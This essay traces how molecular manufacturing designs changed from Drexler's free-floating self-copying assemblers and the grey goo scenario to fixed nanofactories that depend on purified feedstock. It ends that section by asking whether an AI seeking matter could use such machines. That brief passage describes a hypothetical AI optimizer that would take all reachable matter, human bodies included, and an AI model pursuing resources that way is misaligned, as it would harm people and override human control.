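# Desktop nanofactories and free-floating replicators: how the design of molecular manufacturing changed, and what that means for an AI that wants matter

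## Background: building with molecules, and the machines proposed for it

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build objects with machines that control where each molecule reacts. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in 1986 and later called it atomically precise manufacturing. A mature system would build parts from simple chemicals, a few atoms at a time, and join the parts into objects large enough to pick up. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) compares it to a very fast 3D printer for products other than food.

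Nobody has built such a general-purpose system or the small machines that would make it up, so the designs remain calculations, drawings and simulations. Drexler told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015) that the proposal does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, and he complained that critics such as the chemist Richard Smalley had attacked it as though it did.

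### What sets it apart from nanomaterials and ordinary chemistry

"Nanotechnology" includes much that is unrelated to this proposal. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold into designed shapes) and scanning tunnelling microscopes all count as nanotechnology, but none of them allows programmable manufacturing of large structures. Product names add to the confusion. The company ATLANT 3D sells a "Nanofabricator Pro", which, according to *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI*, deposits extremely thin films of material at chosen places on research samples. It does not steer individual molecules to individual bonds.

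Chemists already make molecules in which every atom is where it should be. They choose the ingredients, the temperature and the catalyst, then let enormous numbers of molecules collide at random until the wanted reaction has happened nearly everywhere. This works well for small molecules and repetitive materials, but it gives chemists no way to add two atoms at one chosen spot on a large, irregular structure. Mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules, would make this possible.

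Laboratories can do this on a very small scale. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, removed two hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered silicon surface to expose a reactive site. They lined the site up with a molecule that held a pair of carbon atoms at its tip. Pushing the two together bonded the carbon to the silicon. Pulling them apart broke the bond between the carbon pair and its holder, leaving the pair on the silicon. The push and pull supplied the energy for the transfer, with no heating or electric current at that step. A single pair landed as intended in 184 of 197 attempts, and the group built an X-shaped pattern of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

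Molecular tools can also remove material from a surface. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), at the same Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, designed a tool molecule to pull silicon out of a surface, and it worked in all 163 attempts. These are good success rates for single operations, but a manufacturing system would need vast numbers of operations in sequence, and machines small and numerous enough to carry them out.

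### The machines and their inputs

The smallest of the proposed machines is the fabricator, a single nanoscale device that does mechanosynthesis. It works somewhat like a desktop 3D printer, whose head moves to a programmed point, deposits a dab of plastic and moves to the next. An assembler combines a fabricator and its own controls in one small self-contained unit. In the 1986 picture, an assembler could also build copies of itself, much as a yeast cell reproduces by budding.

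A nanofactory is a machine large enough to see, in which a very large number of fabricators sit in a fixed frame and receive everything they need from outside. An industrial knitting machine is arranged similarly, with hundreds of needles in one bed sharing a motor, a pattern and a supply of yarn. In Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), each fabricator makes one tiny block. In a process called convergent assembly, larger machinery then joins eight blocks into one that is twice as wide, and further stages repeat the step until the blocks are big enough to form a product.

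Feedstock is the purified chemical input that a fabricator can use, such as acetylene, a gas made of carbon and hydrogen. A raw material that contains the right elements may still need processing before it can serve as feedstock, just as crude oil, which is mostly carbon and hydrogen, must be refined into petrol before a car can run on it.

Closure is the degree to which a system can make or obtain everything needed to make another of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book-length survey of machines that copy themselves, divide it into matter, energy and information: the system must be able to shape all its own parts, power the work and direct it. Their everyday example is Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in ore, coal, lumber and rubber from Ford's own mines, fields, mills and plantations and made its own iron, steel, glass, tires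 and engines. By their account it came close to complete closure in the making of cars. (That is closure over cars. A Rouge with full closure over itself would also have turned out a second Rouge.)

Most systems fall short of full closure. Studies of space manufacturing summarised by Freitas and Merkle put the attainable materials closure for particular products at 90 to 96 per cent. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that humans must eat because their bodies cannot make it. Even a lunar factory that makes 96 per cent of its own mass will stop growing without chips from Earth if it cannot make microchips.

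In a 2004 paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need dangerous replicators, Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler gave the example of a blacksmith's tools. A smith can use them to make another set, so in a sense the tools can reproduce, but the smith has to supply the skill and muscle, and someone has to deliver iron and fuel. Phoenix and Drexler call such a system autoproductive, meaning that it can duplicate itself only with substantial outside help.

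### Why copying looked attractive

The interest in self-copying comes from arithmetic. Suppose that one fabricator places a million carbon atoms every second, a usual assumption in the design literature. A carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10⁻²³ grams and a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the yearly output is

10⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ grams,

a little over half a nanogram. At that rate, as Phoenix points out, a single gram takes more than a billion years. A faster device barely helps: a fabricator a thousand times quicker would still make less than a microgram a year.

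Present instruments are far slower than the assumed million placements a second. An automated microscope at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States needed about 900 moves and more than 25 hours to arrange 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper, according to Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula*. That is roughly one move a minute, about 60 million times slower than the assumed speed, and the moves only pushed molecules across a surface.

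So useful output needs huge numbers of fabricators, about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ to make one kilogram an hour at a million atoms a second each. Suppose a fabricator takes an hour to build another one. The original would need about 1.6 trillion years to build them all by itself. If every new fabricator joins in, the population doubles each hour and passes the target after 54 doublings, a little over two days. The hour is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that chemicals, power and instructions reach every unit and that waste heat gets out, which in practice is most of the engineering. But no plausible correction would close the gap between the two times.

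Small machines also have the advantage of processing their own weight in material very quickly. Freitas and Merkle consider a manipulator arm, designed by Drexler, that contains about 4 million atoms. At a million atoms a second, it would process its own mass in about four seconds. They estimate that a chip-making machine weighing several tons would need about 24 days to produce its own weight in chips. The four-second figure covers only the arm, not the frame, power supply and computer it would need.

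Copying also promises to be cheap. In the late 1990s the nanotechnology company Zyvex published a design sketch, reprinted by Freitas and Merkle, that compared an assembler with a semiconductor plant. The plant cannot manufacture itself, so each generation of plants costs more than the last. An assembler made from materials it can handle would cost about as much as its products. Copying can also be shared among devices that cannot copy themselves. In the factory designs that Drexler worked out in 1991 and 1992, as Freitas and Merkle describe them, many such specialist devices together build all the parts of a duplicate factory.

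### Four properties that people run together

A machine that copies itself doesn't have to move around, carry its own instructions or feed on what it finds. A germ does all of these things, and people tend to picture a self-replicating machine as something like a germ. Much of the confusion about molecular manufacturing comes from assuming that these properties must go together.

Freitas and Merkle argue that nobody can say whether a machine copies itself without specifying its inputs. They borrow an example from a 1980 NASA study, in which a robot needs one fuse to work. One conveyor belt brings it robots that are finished except for the fuse, and another brings fuses. The robot plugs a fuse into each one, making exact copies of itself. This counts as replication, but it is trivial because almost all the work was done elsewhere. The Foresight Institute post *self replicating machines and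 risk* applies the same reasoning to nanofactories. A machine that stacks ready-made nanoscale blocks is fairly easy to build from those blocks, and it can then copy itself. A machine that also makes the blocks from raw feedstock would need, by the post's rough guess, a hundred times as much mechanism to copy itself.

The instructions can also be kept separate from the machine that follows them. Living cells carry a full set of plans, and so did Drexler's assembler of 1986. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, a central computer instead sends each step to many simple constructors, which carry it out without storing the plan. They call this inherently safe because a constructor that loses the signal cannot act by itself. It is a strong safeguard against stray machines, but it offers no protection against the person or AI running the central computer.

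Mobility matters less to manufacturing than the popular image of free-floating replicators suggests. A fabricator has to move its tool, but the fabricator itself can stay in place. Zyvex suggested anchoring its manipulators to a surface that would supply power, control signals and materials, so they would not need to move around to get them.

Most of the later argument depends on what materials the machine can use. Freitas and Merkle retell an experiment from the 1960s in which the microbiologist Sol Spiegelman kept the genetic material of a virus, an RNA chain of 4,500 units, in a test tube with a supply of loose RNA units and the enzyme that copies them. Within seventy generations, chains of only 220 units had displaced all the others. They had lost the genes for the viral coat and for the enzyme. They multiplied very quickly in the tube, but could not have survived in nature without the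 prepared supply. A replicator can therefore become faster at copying itself while losing the ability to live on what it finds in nature.

The table compares four cases on the four properties. The last row describes a free-range replicator, a machine that copies itself in an unstructured natural environment and gathers its own materials and energy. In the grey goo scenario, which dates from the 1986 discussion, such machines convert the living world into copies of themselves.

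| | Copies itself | Moves about | Carries its own instructions | Feeds on unprepared matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, by swimming or drifting | Yes | Yes, within the range of its diet |
| Assembler in a vat | Yes | Only within the vat | Yes in the 1986 picture, no with broadcast control | No, it needs the chemicals in the vat |
| Nanofactory | Can make a duplicate if someone supplies and directs it | No | Has built-in computers, but the designs come from outside | No, it needs purified feedstock |
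| Grey goo machine (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The question about AI

The last column bears on an argument about artificial intelligence. Writers on AI risk often describe an optimizer, here meaning an AI that pursues a goal strongly and seeks matter and energy as means to it. They often treat all matter within its reach as usable, including soil, oceans and human bodies. They commonly suppose that it would use molecular machines. Rintamaki notes that some futurists warn of advanced AI systems using the technology to wipe out humanity, though he does not share this worry. Yet the factory designs accept only prepared inputs. A nanofactory that runs on acetylene cannot use soil, however much carbon the soil contains. This may weaken the picture of a powerful AI that turns whatever it finds into what it wants, or it may only mean that the AI would also need mines, refineries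 and power stations.

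## 1986: small assemblers that copy themselves, and the grey goo warning

The first widely read proposal for machines at this scale resembled a factory more than a germ. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a talk given in December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman (1960) started from the remote-controlled hands that nuclear plants used to handle radioactive material. An operator would use such hands to build ten sets a quarter of their size, with lathes and other tools to match. Each small set, wired to the same levers, would then build ten sets a quarter of its own size. After six steps there would be a million of each tool, about 4,000 times smaller than normal.

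Feynman estimated that even a billion lathes of that size would use less than 2 per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe. He expected them to run on electricity from outside, since a tiny engine loses heat too quickly for petrol to explode in it. Freitas and Merkle describe the scheme as a completely teleoperated machine shop. Each machine makes something smaller rather than a copy of itself. Feynman admired living cells, which are tiny yet move about, store information and manufacture substances. He took them as evidence that very small things can do useful work, but he did not propose building machines that work like them. He also thought that people might one day arrange single atoms as they liked, within the limits of chemical stability, but he designed no tool for doing so.

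### 1981: starting from proteins

Feynman's route gets harder at very small scales, because machining handles atoms in bulk and the smallest parts come out irregular. In *Molecular engineering*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler (1981) proposed starting instead with molecules that already work as machines. He matched the parts of a workshop to parts of living things. Collagen can serve as cable, and the rotary motor that drives a swimming bacterium can turn a shaft. The ribosome, which builds proteins by linking amino acids in the order given by a strand of RNA, corresponds to a production line. Its more than fifty protein parts can assemble themselves in a test tube.

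The obvious difficulty was that nobody could predict how a protein chain would fold. Drexler answered that an engineer doesn't need to predict how natural proteins fold, only to find some that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰⁰ different sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, that would still leave 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. (This shows that good designs exist in abundance. It doesn't show how to find one.)

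Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler wanted to use them mainly to build a second generation of machines from tougher, more densely bonded material. The new machines could work in a near-vacuum, or in great heat or cold.

The 1981 paper contains no free-living replicator. Drexler wrote that human operators or larger machines could control the molecular manipulators with electrical signals. He expected molecular production systems to make more production equipment automatically, bringing labour costs close to zero, but a factory can do that without free-living replicators. He compared his emphasis on general-purpose devices to early computer theory, which described what a general machine could do without predicting what practical computers would look like.

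### How the assembler became a small, self-contained unit

Five years later, in 1986, Drexler published a popular book, *Engines of Creation*. It kept the route through proteins and called the second-generation machines assemblers. An assembler would combine the ribosome's ability to follow instructions with the enzyme's ability to make and break bonds, and would use a much wider range of reactive molecules than either. It could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

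Drexler introduced the idea under the heading "Universal Assemblers", which helps explain the later attacks by Smalley and others. Freitas and Merkle point out that the phrase appears only in that heading, and that Drexler denies in his notes to the book that assemblers could build everything that could exist.

The biological model largely explains why the assembler was small and copied itself. Enzymes take their ingredients from the water around them, so a machine modelled on them naturally floats in a liquid and draws its supplies from it. Cells also reach large numbers by multiplying. Drexler's example of a working molecular industry was Eli Lilly's human insulin, which was already on sale and came from genetically altered bacteria. A company with one suitable bacterium can grow a vat of them. In 1986 nobody had a comparable way to put trillions of molecular devices into a frame and connect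 each to a supply line, and copying made the frame unnecessary.

A unit that works alone, however, has to carry everything it needs. Nobody had designed such a machine, but in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler estimated the size of its parts. He allowed for several assembler arms and several more to hold the work, at roughly a million atoms each. He then added tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer of about 100 million atoms. The total was under 150 million atoms, which he raised to a billion to be safe. At the density he had assumed in 1981, a billion atoms would fill a cube about a fifth of a micrometre wide, much smaller than a typical bacterium.

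### The machine in the bottle

An assembler made of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second needs 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, to copy itself. Fast enzymes work at a similar speed, completing a reaction in about a millionth of a second. But the estimate leaves no time for preparing the ingredients or for finding and correcting mistakes.

In chapter 4 Drexler imagined one such replicator in a bottle of chemicals. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours there are

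2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines.

Drexler calculated that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, outweigh the Earth in less than two days, and outweigh the Sun and all the planets together four hours later. The figures are consistent with his assumptions. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, so reaching a ton takes about 65 doublings, or 18 hours, and reaching the mass of the Earth takes about 138 doublings, or 38 hours.

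The same sentence ends with the condition "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before." So the feedstock limit was already in print in 1986, alongside the book's best-known calculation.

The limit is also severe. If the bottle holds one kilogram of usable ingredients and none is wasted, it can supply 5 × 10¹⁶ machines. The population would reach that number after 56 doublings, between 15 and 16 hours from the start. A thousand times as much material would allow only ten more doublings, which would take less than three hours. Exponential growth uses up any fixed stock quickly, so the machines can keep multiplying only if they find a new supply once the bottle is empty.

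In the manufacturing scenes in chapter 4, the assemblers also depend on an artificial setting, a plant that somebody has built and stocked for them. Drexler described a rocket engine growing in an industrial vat. Pumps fill the vat with a milky fluid full of assemblers, which have multiplied in another vat and then received new instructions. The assemblers gather around a "seed" that holds the plans.

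### The machine that eats the biosphere

In chapter 11, where Drexler discussed dangers, the replicators operate outside a bottle. He described the assemblers of chapter 4 as now running on fuel or sunlight and making things, including more of themselves, from common materials. He imagined artificial plants, with leaves no better than the solar cells of the time, crowding out real ones. Tough, omnivorous artificial bacteria were a worse threat, because they could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) quotes this passage before quantifying the threat. Drexler added that such replicators could easily be impossible to stop, at least if people made no preparations.

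This is the grey goo problem. Drexler explained that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, and that the name was meant to suggest how uninteresting the winners might be. He later regretted using the term.

An omnivorous replicator would need abilities that the machine in the bottle lacks. It would have to break down wood, flesh and soil, separate out the useful atoms, convert them into molecules its arms could use, and dispose of the rest. It would also have to work in dirt and weather, with whatever energy it could find. The passage about the biosphere doesn't explain how a machine of a billion atoms could do any of this.

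Drexler's case for the omnivorous replicator rested mainly on a comparison between engineering and evolution. He observed in chapter 1 that cars are faster than cheetahs and jets are faster than falcons, so molecular machines might outdo living cells in the same way. This is a fair reason to expect machines that are stronger or faster than cells, but little reason to expect machines that can feed themselves, since a jet can't gather its own fuel as a falcon does. Bacteria show that a very small machine can live on unprepared matter, so an omnivorous replicator is physically possible. But getting there from a replicator that needs prepared materials is a large engineering problem, which the comparison doesn't solve and which Drexler made easy to miss by using one word for both.

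Popular accounts mostly kept the second machine. According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, the book gives grey goo only two paragraphs and a footnote, but *Omni* magazine brought the idea to a wider public in the same year. By 2004 University of Toronto Magazine was summarising Drexler's scenario as machines powered by the sun, blown about by the wind and feeding on natural chemicals, with no mention of the vat or the bottle. It also noted that many people thought it unfair to associate the scenario with nanotechnology.

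### Precautions, and what disassemblers were for

In 1986 Drexler proposed several precautions against accidents. One was the sealed assembler laboratory, a device about the size of a thumb in which a researcher could direct assemblers by computer. Only information could leave the device, and breaking it open would destroy the contents. For wider use, Drexler suggested assemblers with deliberately limited abilities, which would give people many of the benefits without a general-purpose replicator. He also proposed "active shields", defensive machines that would hunt dangerous replicators somewhat as an immune system hunts germs.

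Drexler recommended guarding against faults inside the machines with redundancy, meaning spare components and repeated instructions, so that the correct ones could override a faulty one. Without it, a copying error might produce a replicator that its designers had not intended. He noted that the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes less than one error in 100 billion operations. If an assembler matched that rate for every atom it placed, about one copy in a hundred would contain a misplaced atom, and the 69 billion machines in the bottle after ten hours would contain some 700 million errors. Nearly all would do nothing or break the machine, but error correction still has to be very good if someone is relying on a large population never to change.

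Drexler proposed the disassembler as a tool to help scientists and engineers analyse objects, though later readers sometimes picture it as the part of the grey goo that consumes matter. He defined it as a nanomachine that takes an object apart a few atoms at a time while recording what it removes, layer by layer. A computer could then use the record to direct assemblers in making a copy of the original. The idea goes back to the 1981 paper, in which Drexler suggested studying a frozen cell by stripping away successive layers, perhaps each one atom thick.

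One such instrument, removing a million atoms a second, would need around three years to work through a cell ten micrometres wide, which contains about 10¹⁴ atoms at the atomic density Drexler used in 1981. Large numbers of instruments could divide the work.

Drexler claimed that molecular tools could take anything apart, arguing that nothing is completely immune to corrosion. An omnivorous replicator would need that ability, but it would still have to turn the fragments into feedstock.

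### 1991: a workshop with pipes

By 1991, descriptions of the assembler gave much more attention to its surroundings. *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book by Drexler and Chris Peterson with Gayle Pergamit, still includes a replicator. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, most of its interior holds a memory tape with the instructions for moving its arms. A small computer reads the tape, and pores at one end let in fuel and raw materials. The replicator can copy itself when someone supplies these special chemicals, and it stops when they run out.

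But the book also includes a small fictional manufacturer, Desert Rose Industries. *Working with Nanotechnology*, a chapter available from the Foresight Institute, describes its plant, where assemblers and nanocomputers work in twelve ponds that range from the size of a kitchen sink to that of a small swimming pool. Each pond has a cooling system, and pipes connect the ponds to rows of containers with labels such as "carbon feedstock", "prepared platinum" and "prefab motors". The owners keep more stock in an underground warehouse. The assemblers build from purified materials and even finished parts, which the business has had to obtain.

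The liquid around the machines also supplies their energy. In another chapter, Foresight Institute's *Bottom Up Technology*, molecular machines build computer memory on the surface of a chip. They pick up ready-made blocks from a solution and run on oxygen and fuel dissolved in it.

*Unbounding the Future* (1991) described a molecular factory alongside the free-floating replicator. The factory works by convergent assembly, joining small parts into larger ones. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's example of a car made from a thousand pieces, each made from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. Ten levels would be enough to get from molecules to the car, since they give 1000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, smallest pieces, and a one-tonne car contains only about 10²⁸ atoms. Drexler put a factory of this kind at the centre of his technical book *Nanosystems* the following year.

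## From 1992: fixed factories, and floating assemblers that depend on supplied chemicals

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) is a technical book about machines made of stiff, diamond-like solids. The early chapters cover the physics that limits such machines, including thermal vibration, friction and radiation damage. The middle chapters present designs for bearings, gears, pumps, motors and mechanical computers. Chapters 13 and 14 describe how these parts could form a desktop factory that turns dissolved chemicals into objects about 20 centimetres across.

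### From dissolved molecules to finished objects

The factory takes in a solution of small organic molecules and first picks out the ones it can use. A receptor in the factory wall has a pocket that fits one kind of molecule. While the pocket faces the liquid, a molecule settles into it. The receptor then turns inwards, and the mechanism forces the molecule out on the other side. A pocket will sometimes catch the wrong molecule, so Drexler puts several receptors in a row, each working on what the last one let through. If each step cut the share of wrong molecules a thousandfold, three steps would cut it a billionfold. The molecules then line up in a regular stream, all facing the same way, and from then on they don't tumble about at random as they would in a chemist's flask.

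The molecular mills come next, and they work with belts and rollers. One belt carries molecular tools, each loaded with a few atoms, and another carries the workpieces. Where the belts meet, each tool presses against a workpiece and leaves its atoms behind. Further along, another set of tools adds the next few atoms. Every workpiece gets the same treatment, so a mill needs no instructions for individual steps, much as a bottling line needs none for individual bottles. But each mill can make only the part it was built for, so Drexler's design uses many different mills to make a variety of building blocks between 0.1 and 1 micrometre wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre).

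Programmable arms do the jobs that vary. In a popular account from 1991, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, Drexler described an arm that presses a loaded tool against the work, draws the spent tool back through a tube down its middle and sends up a fresh one. The cycle takes about a millionth of a second. The arm is short and thick because thermal vibration bends a slender arm more, and a bent arm may form a bond in the wrong place. Drexler thought such arms could keep errors to one in a trillion operations.

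In the 1992 factory, mills make blocks up to a micrometre wide, and larger and larger arms then join the blocks by convergent assembly. Drexler called the single changeover size a simplifying assumption. He also allowed for some arms that build small, unusual blocks, so that a product with one odd component wouldn't need a special mill for it. The factory has ten stages in all, each handling bigger pieces more slowly than the one before. If the stages run from a nanometre (a thousandth of a micrometre) to 20 centimetres, the pieces become about seven times wider at each stage on average.

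The complete system weighs about a kilogram and makes a one-kilogram product in about an hour, so it could make another factory in that time if it can make every part it contains. No single station could do this. A mill that makes one kind of block can't make a mill, and neither can an arm that only joins finished blocks. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, reports a colleague's comparison with an ant colony, in which the queens produce mostly workers that never reproduce. The factory differs in that none of its parts reproduces on its own. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, later assumed a ten-kilogram machine with the same output, which would need ten hours to produce its own weight.

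### Heat, water and the price of propane

According to Rintamaki, Drexler calculated that the factory would give off about 1.1 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as a small electric heater. An earlier chapter of *Nanosystems* describes a coolant that could carry away far more. It is liquid pentane filled with tiny packaged particles of ice, which flow through branching channels and absorb heat as they melt. A litre of this coolant absorbs 120 kilojoules, so the factory would need a little over nine millilitres a second, about two teaspoons. Something outside the factory would have to keep refreezing the ice.

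The by-products depend on the feedstock. Diamond-like products consist mostly of carbon, so making them from organic molecules leaves hydrogen over. Making a kilogram of pure diamond, for example, would use about 1.2 kilograms of propane, a common fuel gas, and leave 0.22 kilograms of hydrogen. Combining that hydrogen with oxygen from the air would produce two kilograms of water and release about seven kilowatt-hours of energy, several times the heat the factory gives off in the same hour. The factory could therefore run partly or wholly on its own feedstock, and Drexler's chapter covers energy output as well as energy loss. Rintamaki doubts the proposed chemical generator, because hydrogen and oxygen normally explode when they react, and he thinks electrical machinery would do the job better.

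Advocates concluded from this that manufacturing could be clean. The Foresight Institute expects a nanofactory to release its waste neatly packaged, often as pure water. The institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter of the 1991 popular book, says that in an advanced process the only waste would be leftover atoms from "a bad mix of raw materials". These claims cover the factory but leave out the refinery that made the feedstock.

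The same omission affects the expected price. Drexler concluded that materials would account for most of the basic cost of production, and Freitas and Merkle put suitable materials, such as propane, at 10 to 50 cents a kilogram. Propane costs so little because an industry already drills for it, separates it and delivers it in bulk. A factory without access to that industry would have to do the work itself or find something to replace it.

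### Merkle's simpler layout

In 1997 Ralph Merkle published a simpler version of convergent assembly, which Freitas and Merkle later extended. Each stage joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, as in the Phoenix factory of 2003. Thirty stages are enough to go from blocks a nanometre wide to one a metre wide.

The arrangement works because smaller machines complete each motion sooner. An arm half as long moves half the distance, so it takes half the time. Suppose the last module needs 100 seconds to join eight half-metre blocks into a one-metre block. A module half that size makes a half-metre block in 50 seconds, or two in 100 seconds, so four such modules can supply all eight blocks. Sixteen modules of half the size again can supply those four, and so on down. No stage holds up the next, and material moves through the factory at about a centimetre a second. Starting empty, the factory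 delivers its first product after 200 seconds, or 300 if no stage can start before the previous one has finished. After that it delivers one every 100 seconds.

Each stage is also half as deep as the one that follows. The factory is about four metres long, and the last module takes up two of them. All the stages that make blocks up to a micrometre wide would together form a layer about four micrometres deep. Nearly all of the factory would therefore be robots large enough to see, with the molecular machinery in a thin film at the back. Freitas and Merkle give the factory a volume of 16 cubic metres. At one cubic metre every 100 seconds, it would produce its own volume of product in just under half an hour.

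These timings depend only on how fast the arms can move and ignore heat. A cubic metre of solid diamond weighs 3.5 tonnes. At Drexler's rate of 1.1 kilowatts of heat for each kilogram made per hour, building one every 100 seconds would release about 140 megawatts, comparable to the output of a small power station. Real products would be lighter because they would contain a lot of empty space. But for anything dense, cooling would limit production to a much lower speed than the arms could reach.

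Errors also limit it. Suppose 99 per cent of the blocks are sound and a single bad one spoils the larger block it goes into. Without testing, 92 per cent of the larger blocks are sound after one stage, 53 per cent after two, and less than 1 per cent after three. The factory therefore has to test blocks along the way and throw out the bad ones. Freitas and Merkle cite Crane's conclusion that discarding defective units allows complex structures to emerge without high accuracy at any one step. They also cite T. Hogg's warning that output becomes very low if the factory rejects too many blocks, and that the drop can be fairly abrupt.

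### How much of the analysis still stands

Few people outside the field have checked these designs in detail. When Open Philanthropy summarised the capabilities that *Nanosystems* claims, it said it didn't fully understand the significance, or even the meaning, of many of the applications. In a more technical review from 2024, Rintamaki concludes that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turn out slower or weaker than the book suggests, but that only a handful of relevant experiments exist.

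He is most comfortable with the claims about single devices. Laboratories have already positioned atoms and molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre. He also finds a million operations a second plausible, because the tips of some force microscopes can vibrate hundreds of millions of times a second. One reader of the review objected that those tips move so fast only up and down, not sideways. Another replied, in effect, that little can be inferred from the limits of a large microscope about an arm at most a thousandth of a millimetre long. That seems right, but it also makes the microscope weak evidence for the claimed speed.

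Rintamaki is more doubtful about the factory. He finds nothing strange in the arithmetic behind the figure of one kilogram an hour, which includes a threefold safety margin on operating speeds. But he leaves the claim "in a state of limbo", partly because nobody is anywhere near achieving convergent assembly and partly because of friction. Later studies of mechanical nanocomputers found sources of friction that Drexler had not counted. One correspondent objected that those losses don't apply to motors and gearboxes. Rintamaki answered that friction in nanomachines is still poorly understood and that the question needs experiments.

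Extra friction would probably slow the factory down before it made the factory impossible. Drag of this kind generally increases with speed, so a designer who found ten times the expected drag could run the machinery more slowly and make a product every day instead of every hour. The factory would be much less economical and take longer to copy itself, but it would still need the same things from outside.

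A second doubt concerns reliability. Drexler assumed that when a part fails, it fails quickly and detectably. Rintamaki agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that some failures may be slow and hard to notice. This is especially a problem for convergent assembly, because a block that deteriorates after passing its test can ruin a much larger part.

Rintamaki also criticises the book for treating very small components as smooth, continuous solids, and would drop such models at the nanoscale even if the alternative needed much more computing. Drexler considered them good for mechanical parts much larger than an atom, and used detailed atomic models for the rest. Rintamaki's chapter-by-chapter reviews end with chapter 5, and he lists the two factory chapters among those still to come. His judgement on the factory therefore rests on a check of its main numbers, and the design still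 lacks a detailed independent review.

### Assemblers that float in a bath of chemicals

Small floating assemblers stayed in the technical literature after 1992, and *Nanosystems* contains one. In chapter 16, Drexler asked how engineers could reach the factory, and worked backwards from it through simpler machines that might build it. One of these is a "minimal" system about a tenth of a micrometre wide, with around 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, compared with a billion atoms in the assembler he imagined in 1986.

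The liquid around this device contains several kinds of molecule that chemists have made in advance. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, each molecule has a useful fragment at one end and a "handle" of several dozen atoms at the other. A receptor recognises and binds the handle, then rotates the molecule into the interior, where a manipulator grips the handle and brings the fragment to the workpiece. Helium fills the interior so that the fragments don't react with anything else on the way.

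The used handles take up more space than the product, so the device has to pump them out. Once in the liquid, they may compete with fresh molecules for the receptors. Drexler suggested changing the used handles so that they no longer fit the receptors, keeping them very dilute, or collecting them in an expandable bag.

Pressure pulses travel through the liquid and squeeze small pistons in the device, which has no engine or computer. Each class of piston responds at a different pressure. At ten million pressure steps a second, the device completes about 200 operations a second, or one per 50,000 steps. At that rate it could build something as complex as itself in about a day. Drexler allowed an error rate as high as one in 100 million operations, which would put a mistake in roughly one copy in five. He gave no method for separating a finished copy from its parent without disturbing the parent's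 interior.

In their 2004 book, Freitas and Merkle described a successor that avoids several of these problems. The Merkle-Freitas assembler floats at room temperature in octane, a liquid hydrocarbon found in petrol, with acetylene dissolved in it. Acetylene is a small molecule and has no handle to discard. A drawer of solid diamond slides through the assembler's wall, carrying up to four acetylene molecules in a short carbon tube. Inside, a rod pushes them out one at a time onto a tool that bonds to them. Two manipulators then build the product in a vacuum. The product slides out slowly through a hole, keeping it sealed, so the parent survives and can start again.

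The octane also solves the hydrogen problem. Acetylene contains one hydrogen atom for every carbon atom, whereas the inside of a diamond contains none. The assembler packs the surplus hydrogen into new octane molecules and releases them into the bath, which already consists of octane. If the small amount of hydrogen on the product's surface is left out, the balance is

9 C₂H₂ → C₈H₁₈ + 10 C (diamond).

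Eight of every eighteen carbon atoms therefore leave as octane. Freitas and Merkle call this a zero-waste system, which is fair in terms of pollution, but it uses the acetylene inefficiently. The solvent also makes acetylene safer under pressure. The gas becomes dangerous above about two atmospheres, while dissolved acetylene is safe up to 17 or more.

The assembler can make products of pure carbon and hydrogen from acetylene alone. To make another assembler, it also needs silicon and tin, or similar elements, for the tips of its tools. Freitas and Merkle call these extra ingredients vitamins. A daughter device needs only 30 atoms of each element, which about a dozen vitamin molecules can supply, at a concentration in the bath of a few parts per billion. If an operator left the vitamins out, the assembler could still make products but could not complete a working copy of itself.

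### What a shared frame saves

About 90 per cent of the carbon atoms in the floating Merkle-Freitas assembler are in its hull, a diamond wall ten nanometres thick that keeps the liquid out. Because each assembler is self-contained, every new one needs its own hull. In a factory, one wall can enclose a very large number of fabricators, so most of each fabricator's atoms can be in its working parts.

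Control adds a similar burden. Freitas estimated in 1999 that a two-armed assembler with outside power and instructions would contain about 16 million atoms. Adding a very primitive computer and a small memory would bring the total to about 86 million. A factory can use one much better computer to control many arms.

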